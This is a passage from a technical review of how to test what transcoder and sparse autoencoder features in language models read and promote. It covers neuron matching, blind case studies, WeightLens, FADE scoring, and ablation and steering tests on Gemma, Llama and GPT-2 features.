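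Even when both lists are coherent, they describe the transcoder, which may not work the way the MLP does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features closely copy a single neuron. Neurons in these models have two input vectors, and a strongly active neuron responds mainly to their sum or difference. In a "neuron feature", the encoder vector matches this sum or difference, and the decoder vector matches the same neuron's output vector. The cosine similarity cut-off for both matches was usually 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of most of these transcoders, neuron features accounted for about half or more of all feature activations.

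For these features, the model's own weights contain the link between the two lists. The evidence for the other features is much weaker. One test compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. Each active feature contributes one response to the transcoder's Jacobian, in which a change along the feature's encoder vector produces a change along its decoder vector. The two token lists describe this same rule in words.

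In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real MLP's. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. So most of the other features' rules seem to describe little of how the MLP responds to small changes, although Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test larger interventions.

Many features also depend on their random initialization. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with about 256,000 features each, changing only the random seed, about 20,400 features had a close match in the other run. About 12,600 of these were neuron features. In transcoders that keep only the $k$ largest activations, the encoder vectors of the other features had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting values. At that cosine, the starting direction still accounts for 23 percent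 of the encoder vector's squared length.

The random part of the encoder vector adds noise to the read list, which could produce a misleading mismatch between what a feature reads and what it promotes. In a transcoder with a different activation function, JumpReLU, most features that still fired had moved well away from their starting values, so the problem depends on the training method.

When a late-layer transcoder feature reads and promotes different tokens, it makes sense to look for a matching neuron first, since this requires only the weights. If the feature's encoder and decoder vectors both match the same neuron, the rule linking the tokens it reads to those it promotes is unlikely to be an artefact of training. If they don't, a similar feature in a transcoder trained with another seed would be some evidence that the rule is real. The neuron check is less useful in early layers,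 where neuron features are rare.

Failing the check doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect specific two-word phrases. For 75.6 percent of the phrases, the best transcoder feature fired most strongly on the phrase itself, compared with close to zero percent for neurons. They also found that transcoder features for the colour red combined two to four neurons, each with several unrelated meanings. These features have clearer meanings than any single neuron, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents them.

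## Testing read tokens against what activates the feature

A de-embedding list predicts which tokens will activate a feature. To test the list, a researcher has to give the model a token and record whether the feature fires. Ablation, the usual causal test, can't check the prediction because setting an activation to zero only removes what the feature writes. Liu and Deng acknowledge that their own ablations can support their lists of promoted tokens but not their lists of read tokens.

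### Nine blind case studies

A researcher who has already seen a feature's top passages may notice only the token lists that agree with them. To guard against this, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* includes nine blind case studies on randomly chosen features from the layer-8 transcoder of GPT-2 small. In each study, the team guessed what the feature fires on before reading any of the text. They could refer to prompts and tokens only by number, but they could compute activations and trace circuits on those prompts and use anything that depends only on the weights, including de-embeddings. In seven of the studies, they also didn't let themselves check which first-layer features were active.

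Feature 355 was one of the two studied without this extra restriction. The team ran 12,800 prompts and picked one of the 11 on which the feature's activation exceeded 11. It fired at position 37 of that prompt, so they traced which earlier features contributed there and read the de-embeddings of the first-layer features involved:

| Position | Evidence | Inferred token | Actual token |
|---|---|---|---|
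| 31 | First-layer feature for opening parentheses | "(" | "(" |
| 35 | Layer-6 feature strongly connected to two first-layer surname features | Part of a surname | "," |
| 36 | First-layer feature for years such as 1973 and 1971 | A year | "1969" |
| 37 | Two first-layer features for semicolons | ";" | ";" |

They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations. A second prompt produced a similar pattern, along with a first-layer feature for "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". They looked at the text only after this, and found "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" in the first prompt. The other top passages also fitted the guess.

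The inference about position 35 was wrong, because the token just before the year is the comma. The layer-6 feature was active one position after the surname, presumably because attention had carried information about the name there. The tokens it inherited from the first layer therefore gave the right topic but the wrong position. The team later noticed that many top passages had a comma before the year, although their circuits had never included a comma feature. When they tested whether the comma matters, the feature's activation was 12.48 on "(Leisman, 1976;" and 12.13 without the comma, so the description didn't need to mention it.

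The nine studies turned out as follows:

| Feature | Guess | Actual behaviour | The team's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | Semicolons in academic citations | As guessed | Success |
| 1447 | The word "All" | As guessed | Success |
| 6569 | Telling or saying something in an interview | As guessed | Success |
| 4911 | "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | As guessed | Success |
| 6414 | Mostly uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | As guessed | Success |
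| 235 | Past-tense synonyms of "catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| 2725 | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | The same, in text of any kind | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A wider range of local contexts | Failure |
| 9030 | "Biology" as a subject of study | Chemistry, psychology, economics and other subjects too | Failure |

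Most of the errors were in breadth rather than topic. The guess for feature 235 was too broad, and those for 2725 and 9030 were too narrow. The grading was somewhat lenient, since the team graded its own guesses and one of the five successes was a correct prediction that a feature would be hard to interpret. With five successes in only nine features, the true success rate for the layer could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 85 percent.

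### Where the blind guesses went wrong

The strongest connections to feature 235 came from first-layer features for "caught", "captured" and "catch", so the team expected it to fire on words with a similar meaning. But its top passages contained only forms of "caught". In all of them, the word was also a participle, as in "was caught", and not a simple past tense. The team then compared two short sentences, first in the original model and then with transcoders replacing all the earlier MLPs:

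| Sentence | Original model | With transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| "He was caught" | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| "He caught the ball" | 0.81 | 9.00 |

GPT-2 can't look ahead, so when it reaches "caught", the sentences differ only in whether "was" came before it and in the position of "caught". In the original model, the activation was about 25 times as high in one sentence as in the other. With transcoders, the ratio was less than 2. Much of the difference must therefore come from parts of the earlier MLPs' outputs that the transcoders fail to reproduce and inherited token lists miss.

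Feature 479 was one of the two outright failures. On three prompts, Dunefsky and colleagues traced it to first-layer features for words such as "estimated", "total", "with" and "revenue", and guessed that it fires on phrases like "with a total estimated". Many of the passages that activated it most strongly fit this guess, but in many of the weaker ones the feature did something quite different. They concluded that they could have recognized from the large attention-head contributions that the feature depends on context. In the "All" study, by contrast, the largest contribution from context was 0.23, compared with 3.5 from a feature at the current position.

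These studies relied on activation data as well as weights. The team used prompts on which the feature fired strongly, and they knew which earlier features contributed on those prompts. Even in the restricted studies, they could see which features after the first layer were active. In the five studies described step by step, the useful token lists came from first-layer features, not from the layer-8 feature's own encoder vector. The results therefore don't show whether the layer-8 feature's own list would have been useful.

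### WeightLens

WeightLens, the procedure that Golimblevskaia and colleagues use to inherit tokens from earlier features, relies much more on the weights. It runs each candidate token through the model by itself, keeps those that activate the feature, and then merges different forms of a word, such as "prepares" and "preparing". It outputs a list of words without using a corpus or having a language model write the description.

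The single-token run is based on the assumption that a token that characterizes a feature should activate it in any context, or with no context at all. This is reasonable for a feature that detects the word "all", but the test excludes features that need context. WeightLens found at least one valid token for 58.8 percent of transcoder features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 percent in Llama-3.2-1B.

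Golimblevskaia and colleagues found layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B the hardest to interpret from weights, and its features suggest why coverage drops in the middle layers. Only about six of them are active at a time, and most respond to very specific patterns in the surrounding text. A token on its own lacks that text, so it is unlikely to activate them. This doesn't explain why the model has so many such features at that depth.

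When WeightLens found no valid tokens for a feature, the activation-based description of that feature also tended to score poorly. Many of these features are probably hard to describe in a short phrase with any method, so low coverage isn't only a weakness of reading weights.

### Four scores for a description

To compare descriptions, the team used an automated framework that some of them had helped develop, *FADE* (2025). It gives each description four scores, with language models writing and judging the test texts:

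- **Clarity:** A language model writes texts that match the description. The score is high if the feature fires more strongly on them than on ordinary text.
- **Responsiveness:** A language model rates how closely ordinary texts match the description. The score is high if the feature fires more strongly on the matching texts than on the others.
- **Purity:** This uses the same ratings, but the score is high only if the feature's strongest activations are nearly all on matching texts.
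- **Faithfulness:** This measures whether changing the feature's activation changes how often the described concept appears in the model's output, so it concerns what the feature writes.

Clarity and responsiveness use the Gini coefficient. In its usual form, this is

$$G = 2A - 1,$$

where $A$ is the probability that the feature fires more strongly on a randomly chosen matching text than on a randomly chosen comparison text. A score of 0.8 means that the matching text wins 90 percent of the time, and a score of 0 means that the feature doesn't distinguish between them.

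Purity uses average precision. If texts are sorted by activation and $r_k$ is the rank of the $k$-th matching text out of $R$, then

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R}\frac{k}{r_k}.$$

Each fraction is the share of matching texts among those ranked at least as high as the $k$-th match.

A feature can have high responsiveness but low purity. Suppose it fires most strongly on plotting code, somewhat less on the word "receptor" and not at all on anything else. A sample of 1,000 texts contains 10 with plotting code and 10 with "receptor", and the description mentions only "receptor". Each "receptor" text activates the feature more strongly than 980 of the 990 other texts, so responsiveness is 0.98. But the 10 plotting texts rank above all the "receptor" texts, which lowers purity to 0.33.

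### How the descriptions scored

The team scored about 250 features per layer in Gemma-2-2B, all with tokens that had passed the single-token run. They compared WeightLens with existing labels on Neuronpedia and with MaxAct\*, a method that shows a language model 15 of a feature's thousand strongest passages. MaxAct\* is the stronger of the two on average, and these are its mean scores beside those of WeightLens (WL):

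| Layer | Clarity: WL | Clarity: MaxAct\* | Responsiveness: WL | Responsiveness: MaxAct\* | Purity: WL | Purity: MaxAct\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

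WeightLens had the highest clarity at all ten layers the team tested. Its responsiveness was higher than that of both activation-based methods only from layer 12 onwards, and its purity was lower at every layer.

The clarity result is less impressive than it looks, because WeightLens descriptions consist of tokens that have already activated the feature. A language model asked to write texts about "apologize" will probably use the word, and the feature will often fire on it again. Even after this filtering, clarity was surprisingly low at layer 10, at only 0.42, probably in part because some tokens that activate a feature in isolation don't activate it inside a sentence.

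The "receptor" example shows why purity falls. The single-token run can confirm that a token activates a feature, but it can't show what else does. Many features that fire on a token also fire in contexts that no list of tokens describes. Activation-based methods start from the passages where the feature fires, so they are more likely to include these contexts.

Adding the feature's promoted tokens to the description lowered average clarity over the ten layers from about 0.63 to 0.56. This is expected because a language model given this description writes some texts around words that the feature promotes but doesn't respond to. It is better for a label to list the tokens that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes separately, as "fires on" and "promotes".

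### Tokens that need company

The example about "receptor" is based on L3F9607, the matplotlib feature in Gemma-2-2B. WeightLens keeps "receptor" and discards "plots" and "plotted", which come from a strongly connected earlier feature. Its description therefore omits the plotting code that accounts for much of the feature's activity.

The toy feature shows how a correct connection can fail this test. It fires on "Smith" only after a Polish first name, so a single-token run would discard "Smith", even though the token's contribution of 1 helps the feature fire in the longer text.

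A simple test can find such cases, though it requires choosing some text. A researcher can try "plots" and an unrelated word in turn inside several lines of matplotlib code and compare the feature's pre-activations, not just whether it fires. If "plots" consistently raises the pre-activation more, the connection is probably real, even if the word never activates the feature in isolation. If "plots" makes no difference in context either, the connection is more likely to be noise.

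### How many features follow single tokens

A read list is more useful when more features respond mainly to particular tokens, and estimates of how many do vary widely. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a layer-15 transcoder of Pythia-410M and judged that 6 fire on one or two tokens regardless of context. For an SAE trained on the same MLP's inputs, they counted 16 of 50.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found much higher shares in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. They estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, while almost 70 percent reconstruct common pairs. Of the first 21 features of the layer-8 SAE, which they labelled by hand, 13 responded to a single token or a small set of tokens, such as "told", "example", or "recipe" and "recipes".

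They attribute this to how SAEs are trained. Short sequences of common tokens occur far more often in the training data than any particular longer context, sometimes by a factor of more than a million. The residual stream at a position also closely resembles what it would be if the model had seen only the last token. An SAE can therefore greatly reduce its reconstruction error by memorizing common tokens. A feature with a clear read list may reflect the statistics of the SAE's training data more than an important step in the model's computation.

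To find which tokens activate each feature, Dooms and Wilhelm ran the vocabulary through the model one token at a time, each after a start-of-text marker. In layer 8, 76 percent of the features responded to at least one token. They then used these results to predict which tokens would activate the same features in other text. The prediction was right about the top token for 39 percent of the features that had responded, and about at least one token for 66 percent. Single-token runs therefore gave at least one correct token for about half of all layer 8 features. A plain de-embedding would probably do worse, because it leaves out everything the earlier layers add.

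In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same GPT-2 SAEs and counted only 364 single-token features across all 12 layers, 91 percent of them in the first. They report this as 1.48 percent, but that is the total divided by the number of features in one layer. The 364 features are 0.12 percent of all 294,912.

Their criteria explain most of the gap. They required one word and its variants to account for at least 60 percent of a feature's 20 strongest activations. The highest activation also had to exceed the second-highest by at least 30 percent of the highest. Taken literally, the second requirement would exclude a feature that fires equally strongly on every occurrence of the same word. The word also had to be complete, which alone reduced the count from 4,227 to 364. A feature for name endings such as "kowski" would fail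 this condition, although its de-embedding list is one of the clearest in GPT-2.

The 76 percent is the share of features that at least one token can activate, and the 0.12 percent is the share in which one complete word dominates in a particular way. The share of a feature's activations that the listed tokens account for would be more useful for judging a read list, but neither study measured it directly.

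Cho and colleagues also tested a method that needs only weights. They selected features whose decoder vector was unusually close to one token's embedding and much farther from any other's. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gave 2,872 features, all of which fired on the expected token at least once in 4,096 passages. This result is encouraging for features with very clear token lists, but they make up only 0.27 percent of the total, and firing once on a token is an easy test to pass.

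### When the SAE leaves the tokens out

The share of token-based features also depends on the design of the sparse network. Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy for memorized tokens is to give the SAE a separate vector for each one:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} + v_t,$$

where $v_t$ is a learned vector that depends only on the current token $t$. The features then have less reason to encode the token, because $v_t$ already supplies much of that information. In these tokenized SAEs, fewer than 5 percent of features activated on any single token. The encoder vectors also had much lower cosine similarities with the model's internal vectors for individual tokens.

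Almost all read lists for such an SAE would probably look like noise, even if the features were easy to interpret from passages. The language model would be unchanged, so the lack of good lists would be due only to the choice of SAE. Dictionary size has a similar but smaller effect. Dooms and Wilhelm found that each feature in larger ordinary SAEs tends to respond strongly to fewer tokens, which should make its list narrower.

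### Checks to run before relying on a read list

The cheapest checks need no corpus, so it makes sense to start with them:

1. **Run the whole vocabulary.** Put each token after a start-of-text marker and record the feature's activation. This exposes false entries, like those at the top of L20F8684's list, as well as activating tokens that the list has missed.
2. **Ignore very weak activations.** Dooms and Wilhelm recommend a minimum, because a weak activation usually means that the input barely resembles the encoder vector. A fixed share of the feature's highest known activation, such as a fifth, is easier to apply across features than one absolute number.
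3. **Put the top tokens into sentences.** Use several unrelated sentences and vary the grammar. Two short sentences were enough to show that the "caught" feature depends on more than the word.
4. **Look at the sources of the activation.** If attention heads supply much of it on a few prompts, as they did for feature 479, a list of tokens for the current position will be incomplete.

The third check can also test whether a feature with an abstract label is actually responding to a few words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applied it to features that seemed to represent reasoning, testing the top 100 candidates for each combination of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a feature's associated tokens into other text significantly raised the activation of between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates. The size of the increase varied, so some of these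 features may also respond to context, but their labels needed to mention the tokens.

If the feature's top passages are available, shortening them directly measures how much context the feature needs. The forum version of *Tokenized SAEs* describes a test that starts with only the last token of a passage and adds earlier tokens until the activation reaches 90 percent of its maximum. A read list can describe the feature well if one token is enough in most passages, but if it usually takes ten, even a coherent list will leave out most of what activates the feature.

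The most informative check is to count, on ordinary text, how often the feature fires when a listed token appears and how often a listed token is present when the feature fires. Suppose a feature fires on 900 of 1,000 occurrences of "receptor", but 3,000 times in total. The first share is 90 percent and the second is 30 percent, so "fires on 'receptor'" is accurate but leaves out 70 percent of the feature's activations. The sample should include weak activations as well as strong ones, since the wrong guess about feature 479 fitted many of the passages that activated it most strongly.

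## Testing promoted tokens against what the feature changes

If a feature has a positive logit weight for a token, that token's logit should rise when the feature fires. Researchers can test this by intervening on the feature. Ablation removes the feature's contribution to the model's activations on text where it fires naturally. Steering sets the feature's activation to a high value to show how this changes what the model writes. Ablation is closer to what people usually mean when they say that a feature promotes a token. Steering can reveal effects that are too weak to notice at normal activations, but it can also push the model into states that never occur on real text.

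### Ablating features with coherent lists

Liu and Deng sampled features whose promoted lists had passed all three of their coherence tests, taking 100 from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they took the passage on Neuronpedia that activates it most and cut it off where the activation peaks. They then ablated the feature and measured the change in the next-token logit of its top token.

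For comparison, they ablated a second feature at the same position and measured the same token again. This matched feature had failed all three tests but had a similar decoder length. They found a match for between 51 and 99 features per layer. These are six of the 16 layers:

| Model | Layer | Pairs | Median change, coherent list | Median change, matched feature | Coherent feature had the larger effect |
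|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 | 89 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 93 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40 | 83 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 92 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 62 | 3.74 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 51 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 logits for features with coherent lists and from 0.02 to 0.13 for matched features. The feature with the coherent list had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. A change of 0.8 logits multiplies a token's odds against an unaffected token by about 2.3, and a change of 7.1 multiplies them by more than 1,000.

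These effects are large, but Liu and Deng report only their size, not their sign, so a feature that lowers the logit of its own top token counts as a success. In the toy model, for example, a later feature's response turned a direct gain of 4.5 logits for "said" into a net loss of 1.5. The test would count this as support for the token list, even though the list has the direction wrong. Such reversals are probably rare near the output, but they may be more common at layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 36 more layers after it.

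The choice of token also favours the features with coherent lists. The test measures each matched feature on the top token of the coherent-list feature it is paired with, where the matched feature's own logit weight is probably ordinary. The result is good evidence that a very high logit weight goes with a larger effect than an ordinary one. To show that coherent lists predict effects better than incoherent ones, the test would also have to measure each matched feature on its own top token.

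This comparison shares a weakness with Liu and Deng's attention ablations. Each feature with a coherent list was ablated where it was strongest, while the matched feature only had to be active. The effects on the whole next-token distribution suggest that this difference matters. Ablating the features with coherent lists gave a median KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.38, compared with 0.0001 to 0.005 for the matched features. If the matched features had written equally strongly toward other tokens, ablating them should have changed the predictions for those tokens. They therefore probably wrote much less, or acted mainly through attention at later positions.

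### Testing whole descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested feature descriptions instead of single tokens. GPT-4o mini wrote each description from one of three kinds of evidence. MaxAct uses the passages that activate the feature most, and VocabProj uses the tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights for the feature. TokenChange sets the feature's activation to a high value on 32 random prompts and uses the 20 tokens whose logits rise most on average and the 20 whose logits fall most.

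Each description then had to pass two tests. In the input test, a second language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature's average peak activation was higher on the first five. If the feature doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences, the description fails, so scores can fall well below 50 percent.

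For the output test, the team had the model continue three short openings, such as "I think", while steering it with the feature. They did the same with two random features, and GPT-4o mini chose which of the three sets of texts fitted the description. Random guessing would score 33 percent. They adjusted the steering strength until the next-token distribution had moved by a fixed KL divergence, so that strong and weak features changed the output by similar amounts. However, two of the four settings for each feature used negative activations, so half of the texts for SAE features with a ReLU came from activations that those features can't have.

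The samples contained 40 features per layer from each SAE, plus 80 ordinary neurons per layer from Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. These are the scores on the output test, with confidence intervals of about two to three points either way:

| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three descriptions joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 49.2% | 56.5% | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP | 35.1% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 49.9% |
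| Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream | 71.8% | 64.2% | 72.0% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP | 49.6% | 48.2% | 53.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1% | 42.8% | 43.4% | 46.9% |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 34.0% | 38.3% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, neurons | 36.9% | 45.8% | 43.8% | 44.6% |

On this test, VocabProj clearly beats MaxAct for Gemma's residual-stream features and the Llama neurons, but does clearly worse for Llama's residual-stream features. The other four differences are small enough to be noise. These results are more mixed than Gur-Arieh and colleagues' conclusion that output-side descriptions beat MaxAct for all models and feature types. Llama's residual-stream result may come from its early layers, where lists of promoted tokens are very rarely coherent. The team did find that VocabProj's output scores were worse in early layers and improved with depth.

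The scores also overstate how often the judge recognized the right texts. If it guessed whenever it couldn't tell, a score of 56.5 percent would mean that it recognized them for about 35 percent of features, and a score of 37.2 percent would mean about 6 percent.

On the input test, MaxAct beat VocabProj in every comparison, by 6.5 points for Gemma's residual-stream features and by 12 to 36 points for the others. Six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma-2-2B features and also preferred MaxAct for inputs and VocabProj for outputs, though VocabProj's lead was smaller than the team had expected.

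### What combining the sources adds

The team combined the sources either by pooling the raw evidence in one prompt or by joining the finished descriptions. Pooling all three sources worked better on the input test, where it scored 66.6 percent on Gemma's residual-stream features, compared with 56.6 percent for MaxAct. Joining generally worked better on the output test.

More evidence didn't always raise the output score. For the same Gemma features, logit weights alone scored 56.5 percent, pooling them with passages scored 52.0 percent, and pooling them with measured changes scored 63.0 percent. The describing model may rely more on the passages when it gets both passages and logit weights, which is another reason to describe separately what a feature fires on and what it promotes. Passages combined with token lists have since become a baseline for other methods. For example, *Disentangling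 MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses the combination to describe what activates neurons.

For 100 Gemma features, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct description with the VocabProj description, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar in 41 percent of cases. In 23 percent, the promoted tokens expressed a broader concept than the passages, and in another 23 percent, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 percent had no clear connection. A mismatch between passages and promoted tokens is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong.

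Promoted tokens can also help find inputs for features that seem dead. The team took 1,850 Gemma-2-2B features with no recorded activations and tried prompts based on the features' VocabProj and TokenChange results. The prompts activated 62 percent of the residual-stream features and 9.1 percent of the MLP features. In 73 percent of the successful cases, a start-of-text marker and one token were enough. Since the team made about 1,600 attempts per feature, it would be useful to know how many features random tokens would have activated.

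### Cost and the discarded embedding lists

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that running MaxAct on all the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B takes $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ operations, compared with $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ for VocabProj and $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ for TokenChange. The MaxAct estimate is based on a small corpus of 25,000 sequences, and a corpus the size of the Pile would widen the gap to seven or eight orders of magnitude.

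The VocabProj estimate matches the size of the matrix multiplication for the model's roughly 240,000 neurons. The TokenChange estimate seems much too low, because it covers only about eight passes over the 1,024 tokens of prompts, while every neuron needs its own pass. Including those passes would raise the estimate to about $3 \times 10^{18}$, well above the one for MaxAct. TokenChange takes little compute for a few features, but MaxAct can record every feature in a single pass over the corpus. For a whole dictionary, VocabProj is the only one of the three that clearly takes little compute.

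The team paired the decoder with the unembedding after comparing all four combinations of vectors and matrices on the input test. For Llama-3.1-8B, descriptions from this pairing passed for 27 percent of features, compared with 16 percent for the encoder with the embedding. Liu and Deng reply that dropping the encoder-embedding pairing hides Llama's early-layer features.

The small sample supports their objection. It contained 64 Llama features, about two per layer. Half came from SAEs on MLP outputs, which don't include the token's embedding. Llama's coherent read lists occur almost entirely in the first third of the model, where the sample would have had only about ten residual-stream features. The comparison is a reasonable basis for choosing one pairing for every layer, but it provides very little evidence about which pairing is better in early layers.

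### Using output scores to choose features for steering

A coherent promoted list doesn't guarantee that amplifying the feature will produce those tokens. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure this with an output score. They amplify a feature on the neutral opening "In my experience," and find which of its 20 top tokens the model now ranks highest. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, they compute

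$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

and subtract the value of $P$ without the intervention. For a likely token, $r/V$ is almost zero, so the score is close to the token's gain in probability. They also compute an input score, the share of a feature's most activating tokens that appear in the same list of 20.

Two Gemma-2-2B features show why both scores are useful. A layer-8 feature has a coherent promoted list, with five forms of "primary" at the top. Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature that promotes forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a fairly coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

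The first feature seems to signal to later layers that the current token is "primary". In a model with tied embeddings, this also puts "primary" at the top of the feature's list of promoted tokens. The feature does change the output, but it makes the tokens that follow "primary" more likely, not "primary" itself.

In samples of 100 features per layer from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero in the first half of each model. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few features scored highly on both.

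Arad and colleagues then steered the models on 50 openings and counted how many listed tokens appeared in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Part of the gain comes from depth, since choosing only late-layer features raised the average to about 0.8. The test is also somewhat circular, because the output score and the count both depend on the same 20 tokens.

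AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test because a language model judges whether the text expresses a given concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. These are the combined scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, new run without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
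| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a weakly supervised method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain from filtering, but this figure compares their filtered features with AxBench's original scores. The improvement over their own unfiltered run is 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. AxBench also pairs each concept with one SAE feature, so discarding a feature removes its concept from the average. The filtered average therefore covers an easier set of concepts than the other methods' averages. Output scores are useful for rejecting features that won't steer well, but these results don't show that SAEs can match supervised methods on every concept.

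A high output score also doesn't confirm that a feature mainly promotes the tokens at the top of its list, since any of the 20 tokens can produce the score. A layer-18 feature has "contact" as its top token and an output score of 0.22, but amplifying it makes the model repeat "lenses", which is much further down the list. This looks like a milder version of the "primary" problem.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour aren't the best set for steering. Features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, which suggests that SAEs often split one behaviour across several features. Intervening on just one of them can therefore understate their combined effect.

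### Why single transcoder features steer poorly

Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that steering one transcoder feature at a time rarely had much effect on the described concept, whichever method had produced the description. Scores for this effect rose only in the later layers. They attribute the weak effect to redundancy, since a transcoder feature carries only part of what one MLP adds and other components may write much the same information.

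Suppose five MLPs in a row each add 1 to the logit for "said", and its only competitor has a logit of 0. Ablating a transcoder feature that carries one of these contributions lowers the probability of "said" from 99.3 to 98.2 percent. A residual-stream SAE feature after the fifth MLP could represent the whole sum, and ablating it would lower the probability to 50 percent. The transcoder feature's list of promoted tokens is still correct, and ablating the feature lowered the logit for "said" by exactly the predicted amount. The small drop in probability shows only that the model doesn't depend on this feature alone.

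The size of the write can't be the whole explanation, though. Gur-Arieh and colleagues adjusted the steering strength so that every feature produced the same KL divergence, yet SAE features from MLP layers still had lower output scores than those from the residual stream. Reaching that divergence may have required activations far above a feature's normal range, producing effects it never has on real text. Some token lists may also be wrong because they leave out indirect paths, which would fit Query Lens's improvement for transcoders.

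Comparing the measured logit change with the feature's direct contribution helps tell these cases apart. If both are small and positive, the list of promoted tokens is probably right and the feature is one of many contributors. If the direct contribution is large but the measured change is near zero or negative, later layers are cancelling the feature's write. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest intervening on groups of features or whole circuits instead, which would show what redundant features do together. For a fair test, a researcher should choose the group before looking at its effect and compare it with a control group whose writes have a similar total size.

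### Before claiming that a feature promotes a token

Ablation at ordinary activations is the best starting point. The following test keeps the sign of each effect and includes weak activations as well as strong ones:

```text
choose 200 positions where the feature fires,
spread evenly from weak to strong activations

at each position:
    run the model normally and with the feature ablated
    change = normal logits - ablated logits
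    change = change - mean(change)      # over the vocabulary
    record change for the listed tokens and control tokens
    record the direct contribution to each of them

print for each token:
    the median change
    the share of positions where the change is positive
    the correlation between change and direct contribution
```

The control tokens should be about as common as the listed ones. Repeating the test with a control feature whose activation multiplied by decoder length is similar also helps, as does measuring each feature on both features' top tokens. This avoids the main weaknesses of Liu and Deng's comparison.

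A token's centred logit can rise without the token becoming more likely, since a stronger competitor may rise even more. If the claim is about probability, the test should also record the change in log probability. The claim should be narrower if the token rises only when the feature fires strongly, or only in a particular kind of text.

A useful next check is to amplify the feature on a few neutral openings and read the continuations. If they contain words that usually follow the listed tokens, as "school" follows "primary", the feature probably marks the current token, and the label should reflect this. If the listed tokens themselves appear in sensible sentences, the label can be more direct, such as "raises the logit of 'freezer' by a median of 1.2, with a positive effect at 85 percent of the positions where it fires".
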